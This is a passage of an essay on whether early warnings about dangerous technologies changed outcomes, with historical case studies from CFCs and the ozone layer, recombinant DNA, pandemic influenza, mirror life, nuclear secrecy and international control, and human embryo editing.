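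*Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a planning rule that doesn't require a single date: for many purposes, a plan should produce results before AI can make civilisation-wide changes, because those changes will probably disrupt any plan that takes longer. A commenter on the post still thinks that most people should concentrate on short timelines, arguing that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little and that people think more realistically about the near future. The commenter has most sympathy for the counterargument that work on improving the future has more effect if AI comes late, but doubts it.

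The date writers plan for affects which pathway they should choose. Enlightenment and recruitment can take a decade or more, while a proposal ready for the next policy window can matter within weeks. Similarly, Forethought thinks that if AI research is automated by 2027, outreach to school pupils and university students is worth much less, and detailed plans built on today's techniques are worth most. Urgent work can also help in the longer term, because the people who write an urgent plan will still be there, with more experience, if the deadline passes and nothing has happened.

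## Historical warnings that were followed by action

Between 1974 and 2024, scientists and one historian published warnings about the ozone layer, genetic engineering, pandemic influenza and a kind of bacterium that nobody can yet make, and action followed in all four cases. Dated documents from each case let us check how soon the decision came after the warning, how closely it matched what the writers wanted, and what other pressures officials faced to make it.

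### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced refrigerants that were flammable, corrosive and sometimes deadly, and they later turned out to be excellent propellants for spray cans. Annual sales of CFC aerosol cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*. The compounds seemed safe because they react with almost nothing. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, explained why that was the danger. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from that light, in two steps:

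Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and can start again, so a little chlorine destroys a great deal of ozone.

That September Molina and Rowland called publicly for a ban on releasing CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, replied that the theory was unproven and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed harm. Some consumers gave up spray cans. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in a 1976 report, and American regulators banned most CFC aerosols in 1977 and 1978. Most other countries did little to restrict CFCs. The chemicals were easy to replace in spray cans, which could use a pump or a different gas. They had no cheap replacement in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and producers kept supplying them for those uses.

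Times Higher Education's *'Hole' feels the full force of small cogs* credits the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi with reporting the ozone hole in 1984, a year before the British Antarctic Survey confirmed it. The discovery surprised researchers, according to the American Meteorological Society's *The Ozone Layer*. They had expected gradual thinning, but much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, in September 1987.

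The hole can't explain everything governments did to protect the ozone layer, although in the popular story it frightened them into the treaty. Times Higher Education comes close to that story when it describes the hole as having "provoked" the international effort. But the American aerosol ban came seven years before the British paper on the hole. Countries adopted the Vienna Convention, the agreement under which they negotiated the protocol, in March 1985, two months before the paper appeared. And when governments signed the protocol in Montreal, scientists were still arguing over whether chlorine, solar activity or shifting winds had caused the hole.

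In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Edward Parson gives more weight to scientific and technical assessments, in which international expert panels agree on what they know. A large assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization, published in 1986, projected serious long-term ozone losses if CFC production kept growing, regardless of what was happening over Antarctica. It gave negotiators who had disagreed for years a shared estimate to work from.

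The treaty's terms fit Parson's account fairly well. Countries agreed to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the 1990s, which was a sensible response to a forecast of slow loss but a weak one to a hole that had already opened. Still, the negotiators in 1987 had all seen the pictures from Antarctica, and nobody can show that the pictures had no effect on them. The hole's effect is easier to see in what happened next. In March 1988 an expert panel linked the Antarctic losses to CFCs and reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere as well. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

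Another rival explanation, that the treaty succeeded because industry had found substitutes, helps to explain why companies stopped resisting limits but not why anyone had proposed them. Some companies were looking for substitutes before anyone had reported the ozone hole, but DuPont largely gave up around 1980 because nobody would pay extra for them while CFCs remained legal. By 1986 it was telling officials that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market. Parson's chapter on industry's technical innovation covers 1987 to 1992, mostly after the treaty was signed. A treaty also appealed to American producers because they feared new domestic limits that their foreign competitors would escape.

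*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits scientists, consumer boycotts, public policy and technical innovation. That is probably right, but the four weren't independent. The boycotts depended on someone first publishing a reason to think spray cans damaged the ozone layer.

Someone else might soon have published the same warning if Molina and Rowland had not. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone described chlorine as a possible destroyer of stratospheric ozone in the same year, in a paper that Rowland's retrospective note, *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), lists beside his own. Other scientists could easily have gone on from there to CFCs, so Molina and Rowland may have gained the world only a year or two. Even that could have mattered, because a two-year delay would have pushed the American aerosol ban to 1980, just before an administration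 hostile to new regulation took office. The theory also allowed scientists to make sense of the ozone hole when it appeared. Of the four warnings, this one most plausibly changed a physical outcome, although getting from the paper to a treaty took thirteen years, a series of assessments and the discovery of the hole over Antarctica.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 researchers could put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some biologists worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers and give them cancer. A group of these biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate. The biochemist Paul Berg gathered a small committee in April 1974.

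Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the dangers. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter also proposed an international conference and a federal advisory committee to write guidelines. Its eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and stood to lose more than most from a pause.

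Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the moratorium. In February 1975, between 134 and 150 scientists (accounts differ) met at Asilomar, in California, along with a few lawyers and some reporters. They agreed to replace the moratorium with containment rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be riskier. Some experiments required sealed laboratories, and others required strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, made these rules binding on its grant holders.

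It is hard to find another cause for the pause. There had been no accident, lawsuit or election, and the pause matched the letter in timing and scope. But private conversation had already led to some restraint. Berg had shelved his own plan to put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria in 1971, after a colleague objected, and several of the other signatories were among the few people able to do such experiments. The letter turned one circle's scruples into a rule for everybody else, including laboratories abroad that the signatories couldn't have telephoned one by one.

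It is less clear whether the rule was needed. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, reports the criticism that the process was too alarmist and created unfounded public fears. Those fears were strong enough that in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT. The suspected hazards never appeared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Berg was less sure. In a 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, a history of science magazine, he said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do", but added that he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it again.

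Defenders reply that the signatories had claimed only that the hazards were possible and that nobody had measured them, which was true. The full pause also lasted only about seven months. Finding out about the hazards seems worth that delay, though some experiments waited much longer for approved laboratories and strains. Defenders add that scientists kept control of their field, since Congress considered several bills to regulate the research and passed none.

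Other critics think the meeting discussed too little, because the organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, written 25 years later, describes an elite gathering that hoped to let the science proceed without undue risk. People who thought the science itself needed public debate had little chance to say so. The organisers reply that the participants barely agreed on containment in four days, and would hardly have managed it if they had also had to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering. This is a persuasive defence of the meeting's agenda, but it explains less well why nobody convened a comparable meeting on the excluded subjects in the years that followed.

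The letter therefore had the most direct influence of all the warnings, and that influence was on how laboratories should handle a suspected risk. It probably prevented little harm, because the risk seems to have been small.

### Pandemic influenza

The influenza case differs from the others because the hazard is natural and the warning came in a history book, John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, about the 1918 pandemic. The case is also the clearest example of a powerful person reading a text and then acting.

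President George W. Bush took the book on holiday to his Texas ranch in August 2005. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, later told ABC News that Bush gave her his copy when he came back, saying that such a pandemic happened every hundred years and that the country needed a national strategy (Good Morning America, *George W. Bush in 2005*). He announced one on 1 November. The Week's *Avian Flu* puts its cost at $7.1 billion, mainly to develop vaccines and stockpile drugs. Barry was a witness the next day at the U.S. Senate hearing *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness* (2005).

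Townsend was speaking in April 2020, during another pandemic, when a story about a far-sighted president had an obvious appeal. The book had been on sale since 2004, although the ABC account says Bush read an advance copy of a new book. Better evidence comes from October 2005, when the Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops* reports Bush himself saying that the book had heightened his concern. By then, according to an editorial in the Los Angeles Times (2005), he had also raised avian flu with the presidents of China and Russia and the prime minister of Thailand.

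So the book reached him and he cared about it. But a timeline by the Trust for America's Health, a public-health organisation, shows that the health department had released a draft pandemic plan for public comment in August 2004, a year before the holiday. A strain of bird flu called H5N1 had killed about 60 people since 1997, and health authorities feared that it would start to spread between humans. In his November speech, published by the White House (2005), Bush described SARS, a virus that had spread from China to Canada within a month, as a preview of the disruption a flu pandemic could cause. Hurricane Katrina had also just struck, and few politicians wanted to look unprepared for a disaster after that. Some critics still thought the administration was late.

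A plan of some sort was therefore coming. Health officials already wanted its main contents, vaccines and antiviral drugs, regardless of Barry's history of 1918. The book may have added presidential attention, which affects how fast a draft moves and how much money comes with it. One proposal had a closer connection to the book. Bush cited Barry when he asked Congress to let active-duty troops enforce a quarantine. In 2006 Congress widened the president's powers to use troops in an epidemic, and in 2008 it repealed the change.

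The rest lasted longer, though unevenly. Congress provided about $6 billion within a year. White House records list an implementation plan in May 2006 and progress reports until July 2007. The administration also told states, cities and businesses to prepare on their own and not to count on a federal rescue, as Neergaard reported in *White House Releases National Pandemic Response Strategy*. Then attention moved elsewhere. During the mild flu pandemic of 2009, officials handed out tens of millions of protective masks from the national stockpile and mostly didn't replace them. A project to build cheap ventilators for the stockpile had delivered none when Covid-19 arrived.

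Institutions and knowledge proved more useful than supplies. An agency that Congress created in 2006 to develop medicines and vaccines for emergencies helped pay for the Covid-19 vaccines. Planners in those years also studied how American cities had fared in the 1918 flu pandemic and concluded that closing schools and banning gatherings early could slow an epidemic. Health departments used that advice in 2020. The pandemic Barry wrote about therefore influenced the response to Covid-19 through the planners' own research, regardless of how his book affected the president.

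The book probably sped up the response by some months and accounted for an unknown share of the money. It is a good example of a text reaching the right reader, but that guaranteed little fifteen years later, because a stockpile needs new money every few years and the president who loved the book had left office.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Nearly all life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. *Mirror life* would be an organism built entirely from the opposite forms. It doesn't exist and can't evolve from existing life, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some large molecules.

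In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in *Science*, and in an accompanying 299-page technical report, that a mirror bacterium might be extremely hard to stop. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by molecular shape, as do the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would fail for the same reason. Fewer nutrients would suit a mirror bacterium, but a sufficiently robust one could still spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

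They recommended, in a passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with engineered safeguards, unless compelling evidence of safety emerges, and that funders say they won't support such work. They did not ask for limits on mirror molecules, which have medical uses.

Several of the authors had wanted to make mirror organisms themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had worked toward a mirror cell and now fears the result, told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the steps needed to build one. These authors changed their minds while writing the analysis, so some of the people best placed to build mirror organisms had changed their plans before anyone else read it.

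Responses came quickly for a technology that doesn't exist:

- *February 2025.* Nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, according to ECOticias. Meetings followed in Paris and Manchester.
- *2025.* UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders.
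- *February 2026.* The World Health Organization published an explanation of the risks, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026).
- *March 2026.* The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines.
- *July 2026.* The United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.
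- *September 2026.* Scientists and policymakers met in Singapore to draft recommendations on governance.

The American measure has the most force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful. It lists seven kinds of outcome, and a footnote to one of them, on enhancing an agent's harmful consequences, adds the creation of mirror organisms.

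Officials wrote this policy to carry out a presidential order on risky pathogen research, not in response to mirror life. The NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as a milestone in keeping the director's promise of strong, transparent oversight of the research that the NIH supports. But the footnote is unusual enough to help trace where the idea came from, because a mirror bacterium isn't an enhanced version of any existing germ and so fits its category awkwardly. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) observes that most of the seven categories go back to an American report of 2004, and that the footnote is in line with the thinking of many who signed the *Science* article. He doesn't claim to know who added it, but their thinking seems the most likely source.

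UNESCO's recommendation has a similar history. The UNESCO committee had planned a report on synthetic biology for 2024 and 2025 anyway, as one of its concept notes shows. In both cases the warning added content to a document that officials were already preparing, much as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

The gaps are large. No binding international ban exists, and the American rule doesn't prohibit all privately funded work, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. But institutions that take federal money for life sciences research must look for such work and report it every year. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In *Danger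 in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told The Biologist he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies hadn't set a moratorium at once.

Researchers also disagree about where to stop. The last step, assembling a mirror cell that reproduces, is easy to forbid because almost nobody wants to take it, but earlier steps are useful. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by writers from the National University of Singapore, reports no consensus on this, since the same tools may yield new drugs.

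The danger may also be overstated, and nobody can test it without building mirror bacteria. Michael Kay, one of the 38, said there wasn't yet enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, as well as easier for it to hide from the immune system. If mirror bacteria would be harmless, the world has given up very little by not building them, since WHO sees few benefits in mirror life that chemical synthesis of mirror molecules couldn't provide.

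The article's influence on these policies is about as clear as this kind of influence gets. Governments showed no sign of acting before it appeared, and WHO's document is largely a summary of the 2024 article and report. Without the article, technical progress would probably have prompted somebody else to assess the risks thoroughly at some point. According to WHO, scientists had discussed them informally for decades, but nobody made a thorough assessment until building such a cell became a realistic prospect.

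The warning's influence on whether anyone makes mirror life is still unknown, because nobody can make it yet. WHO estimates that the ability is probably at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates ten to thirty years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. Progress in AI might shorten that time. So far, following the rules has only meant not doing something that was impossible anyway. It will be harder when a privately funded laboratory is two years from success and has a reason to continue.

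### What the cases have in common

In each case, a small number of people could do most of what was needed. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and few laboratories could recombine DNA in 1974. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post about the 2024 article, describes mirror biology as a minor field with little funding. Many of the researchers who had been working toward a mirror cell signed the warning. One reader was enough to get the influenza plan started.

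Three of the four warnings also came with a specific request: to stop releasing CFCs, to postpone two types of experiment, and not to build or fund mirror bacteria. People could therefore tell whether they were complying. Barry's book contained no draft plan, and officials used what they already had. Its effect is also the hardest of the four to separate from other influences.

The people who had to give something up could usually keep most of what they wanted. Spray cans worked without CFCs, biologists could keep recombining DNA in weakened bacteria, and drug developers can make mirror molecules without mirror cells. CFCs were harder to replace as refrigerants and solvents, and agreement on those uses took a decade longer than agreement on spray cans.

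Four cases can't establish that a warning is more likely to succeed if it concerns few actors, asks for something definite and offers a substitute. Suppose that 60% of all technology warnings concern a small number of actors, and that this makes no difference to whether anyone listens. Four randomly chosen successes would still all share that feature about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), which is too often to rule out coincidence. These four also weren't chosen at random. They are famous because something happened, and their common features are easy to spot afterwards. The cases aren't independent either, because people campaigning against mirror life deliberately borrowed Asilomar's name and example.

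People also need the least persuading when there are few actors, a clear request and a cheap substitute. Barnett and colleagues, who think incentives decide these outcomes, could accept every one of these cases and say that the warnings worked where people had little to give up. The aerosol ban and the mirror-life footnote fit that explanation. The pause before Asilomar fits it less well, because Boyer and Cohen agreed to put off some experiments with the most promising technique in their field when nobody was forcing them to.

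## Historical warnings that failed or helped the danger along

The best-documented cases of early analysis that didn't achieve what its writers wanted concern nuclear weapons. Between 1934 and 1946 physicists foresaw an atomic bomb, tried to stop the research behind it from spreading, urged governments to build one before Germany did, argued against dropping it on Japan without warning and helped draft plans to abolish it. Most of what they wrote was secret at the time. A secret memo can reach a minister directly, but it can't build public support or expose an official who ignores it to public criticism, so its success or failure is weak evidence of what a published essay could do.

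### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany to London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the first reaction would cause two more, then four, then eight. Eighty doublings would reach about 10²⁴ nuclei, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a British patent in 1934 and asked the government to keep it secret, which it did until 1949.

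Admirers credit Szilard with foreseeing a dangerous technology years ahead and reducing the risk. Katja Grace checked that story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted, appear in MIRI's *New report* (2015). Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that such weapons might matter in a war with Germany. But his patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and Grace couldn't tell which he had intended.

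The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, defends the people who took no notice of Szilard. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed, because nobody discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, until December 1938. Much of the patent describes reactions between beryllium and carbon that would at best have passed particles back and forth without multiplying them. Late in 1938 Szilard gave up on the idea and suggested to the British Admiralty that the patent be withdrawn. A few weeks later he heard about fission and saw at once what it might mean. Wellerstein thinks this readiness was the real achievement, which fits Dafoe's view that early work matters more for preparing people than for producing documents.

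Szilard had also seen how hard it would be to act early. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He wrote that many people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action", which is the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

### The French refusal

Szilard heard about fission in New York in January 1939 and wanted physicists to stop publishing on whether it released spare neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which reconstructs the episode from letters, cables and interviews. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that fission might lead to bombs and that he would send a cable if his American colleagues agreed on any restrictions. Two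 days later Fermi wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

A chain reaction depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, and that number was still unpublished. The Columbia physicists estimated it at about two, and Fermi reluctantly accepted a majority decision to hold the paper back. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but editors would delay printing them while copies circulated privately in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret.

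Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had seen a press report that wrongly suggested an American laboratory had already announced the main result. They also thought that a bomb was many years away but nuclear power was close, and that whoever published first would get the money to develop it. Joliot believed in open science, and the group found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

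On 22 April *Nature* published their estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Germany promptly wrote to the education ministry and the War Office, and a physicist in Britain warned his government. By the end of the month Germany had a secret nuclear project. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort had come "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

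That may exaggerate what secrecy could have achieved. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that once fission was public, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. German physicists could have made the measurement themselves. Paul Harteck, one of those who wrote to the War Office, later said he did so because research lacked support, and he would still have wanted money even if the work had been kept secret. Szilard could probably have gained a few months at most. Even that might have mattered, because scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission anyway after war broke out in September.

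Szilard campaigned privately, and an ordinary research paper prompted governments to act. The case therefore shows how hard it is to withhold information, but provides little evidence about whether a public warning would have worked.

Szilard had more success the following year. In May 1940 he persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to withhold a paper on what later became the plutonium route to a bomb. That summer a committee under Gregory Breit began screening American papers on fission before publication, without any government order. Ernest Lawrence, one of the physicists who agreed, told Breit he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Germany was then overrunning France, which probably persuaded more people than Szilard's arguments had. Even successful secrecy had limits. German scientists worked out the plutonium idea for themselves in July, and Soviet scientists inferred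 that America was building a bomb when the names of prominent physicists vanished from the journals.

### The graphite result

One withheld measurement is said to have changed the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure. Eventually a senior colleague also asked Fermi to keep it secret.

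In January 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite in Heidelberg and got a discouraging result. *Piles of piles* (2020) repeats the conventional account, in which Bothe's error made Germany drop graphite as a moderator and depend on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos kept disrupting the supply. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure for graphite might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

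More recent work casts doubt on this. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program* describes research led by Patrick Park at Princeton, which found that Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were as pessimistic as Bothe's. The Americans succeeded with graphite because later that year they found a petroleum coke in Pennsylvania with exceptionally little boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons. Park's team also simulated Bothe's experiment and concluded that his graphite was even worse than he had reported. Another German physicist had measured the boron in it, so the Germans knew about the impurity, but they lacked purer graphite.

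Ord adds to the doubt by pointing out that Soviet physicists published a correct account of graphite's properties in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Withholding the figure looks like a sensible precaution that made almost no difference, though nobody could have known that in 1940.

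### Two warnings that asked for a bomb project

In August 1939 Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a private letter to President Roosevelt. It explained that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and asked for government support for a large experiment. In the popular account, given in Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, the letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project", the American programme that built the bomb.

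The large-scale American bomb programme began about three years after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Roosevelt first set up a small committee, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. The American programme spent $15 million in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein says that one of Roosevelt's advisers already knew about fission and that a similar committee would probably have formed without the letter. By 1941 American officials had concluded that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs would take too much effort to build during the war.

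A different document led to their change of mind. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made of the rare isotope uranium-235 would need kilograms of it, whereas physicists had been imagining tonnes of ordinary uranium. They kept the result secret and warned the British government in a memorandum that Germany might be developing such a weapon, that no shelter would protect against it and that the only effective reply would be the threat of a similar bomb. They added that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

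The memorandum led to a British committee, which reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The head of the American committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Lawrence what the report contained. The case for a bomb soon reached Vannevar Bush, the senior American science administrator, who took control of the research and turned it into a programme to make bombs.

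Of the nuclear documents, the Frisch–Peierls memorandum has the strongest claim to have influenced events. The decision followed its reasoning. The Americans had been working in a different direction and, according to Ord, hadn't considered the design the memorandum relied on until the British explained it to them. Soviet physicists worked out the same design independently, so somebody would have built a bomb eventually, but perhaps not by 1945.

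Frisch and Peierls got what they asked for, and the result was the weapon they feared. Their defenders can say that the request was right on the evidence they had, since nobody in Britain could rule out a German bomb. But Germany never came close to making one. The warning described a race to build the bomb, so the reasonable response was to work quickly, yet by 1945 only one country was close to succeeding. The two men had told only their own government, so the memorandum didn't alert Germany. It still promoted the bomb to its readers, because explaining why a weapon is dangerous also explains why an army would want it.

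### The Franck Report

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the bomb was nearly ready. Seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, including Szilard and led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, wrote a secret report on the bomb's political consequences. The *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report, predicted that the United States could keep its monopoly for a few years at most and that an arms race was certain without effective international control. The committee advised against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb first, because using it without warning might destroy the trust needed for a later agreement.

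Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory's work, passed the report to the other members of a four-man scientific panel that advised the government. According to a Stanford University timeline, he took it to Los Alamos on 14 June. Two days later the panel reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. A petition that Szilard circulated in July never reached President Truman.

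The committee's forecast was accurate. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of American and Soviet warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Advisers close to the decision read the committee's work, but the decision didn't change. Taking the advice may not have prevented the race, because the Soviet Union already had a bomb programme and spies inside the American one. It expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, but a public demonstration would have proved the same thing.

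Because its report was secret, the committee could not go around the officials who disagreed with it. One member, Eugene Rabinowitch, asked the army to declassify the report in January 1946, when scientists were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy. In a note that Wellerstein quotes on Restricted Data, the officer who forwarded the request guessed that the aim was to show that scientists had recognised the problems "some time before the bombs were dropped". By then the report could help the committee's reputation in the debate over civilian control, but the decision it addressed had been made five months earlier.

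### The plans for international control

The Franck committee's proposal for international control of nuclear weapons got much further than its advice about Japan. Bohr had privately urged international control on Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, without success. After Hiroshima, scientists could campaign for it openly, and by the end of 1945 they had formed several groups to do so. Within a year of the bombing, the United States formally offered to give up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, attribute this partly to the scientists' new prestige, but also to widespread fear of the bomb, the recent memory of a terrible war and the growth of American influence abroad. The bombing of Hiroshima presumably did more to create that fear than any essay could.

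The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which leaked soon after its completion in March 1946, proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's supply of bomb materials and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread the plants among several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed. America would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN that June, in a public speech that opened, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators that no great power could veto. He also wanted the process to start with a survey of Soviet resources, before America revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway having given up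 very little. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy all atomic bombs, which only America had, within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain.

In December ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everybody understood as a veto. Talks continued until the Soviet test in 1949. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency that followed in 1957 was much weaker, as the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

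Baruch's changes didn't help, but Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that the other causes were enough to produce it. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world and little trust in each other, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also admit that historians know far less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

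We can learn more about public writing from this case than from the other nuclear cases. A policy window of the kind Kingdon described had opened in Washington, and officials adopted a radical idea within months. But Kingdon studied decisions that one government could make alone. Here the Americans could only offer a plan, and nothing that scientists published in Chicago could force Stalin to accept inspectors.

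### Human embryo editing

Scientists who called for restraint in editing human embryos wrote in public from the start, and most of their colleagues listened. By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made altering genes cheap and fairly precise. Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants. That March, one group of scientists wrote in *Nature* asking researchers not to modify human reproductive cells at all. Another group, writing in *Science*, discouraged any clinical use while society discussed the question. The second group included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. In December an international summit declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. That same month, the US Congress barred regulators from considering applications for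 trials with edited embryos.

In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. He knew of the calls for restraint. He kept the work largely secret, although a few foreign scientists had heard of his plans and didn't warn the public. By then the calls had become less clear. The American national academies had said in a 2017 report that trials might be permissible for serious diseases, under strict conditions and if no reasonable alternative existed. He reportedly took this as encouragement, though his experiment plainly failed the conditions, since there are easier ways to avoid HIV.

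Firmer rules came quickly. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China already had guidelines against such work, but they carried little force. In 2021 it changed its criminal law to make implanting edited embryos a crime, and WHO published a framework for governing the technology the same year.

The scandal explains the timing of these measures better than the 2015 warnings do. A government embarrassed in front of the world had reason to punish somebody, whatever scientists had written three years earlier. The warnings probably helped by establishing in advance what would be unacceptable, so that scientists could condemn He within hours for breaking an understood rule and he couldn't easily claim that the question had never come up. Nobody knows how many other researchers the warnings deterred, because people rarely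 announce experiments they decided not to do.

### Information hazards

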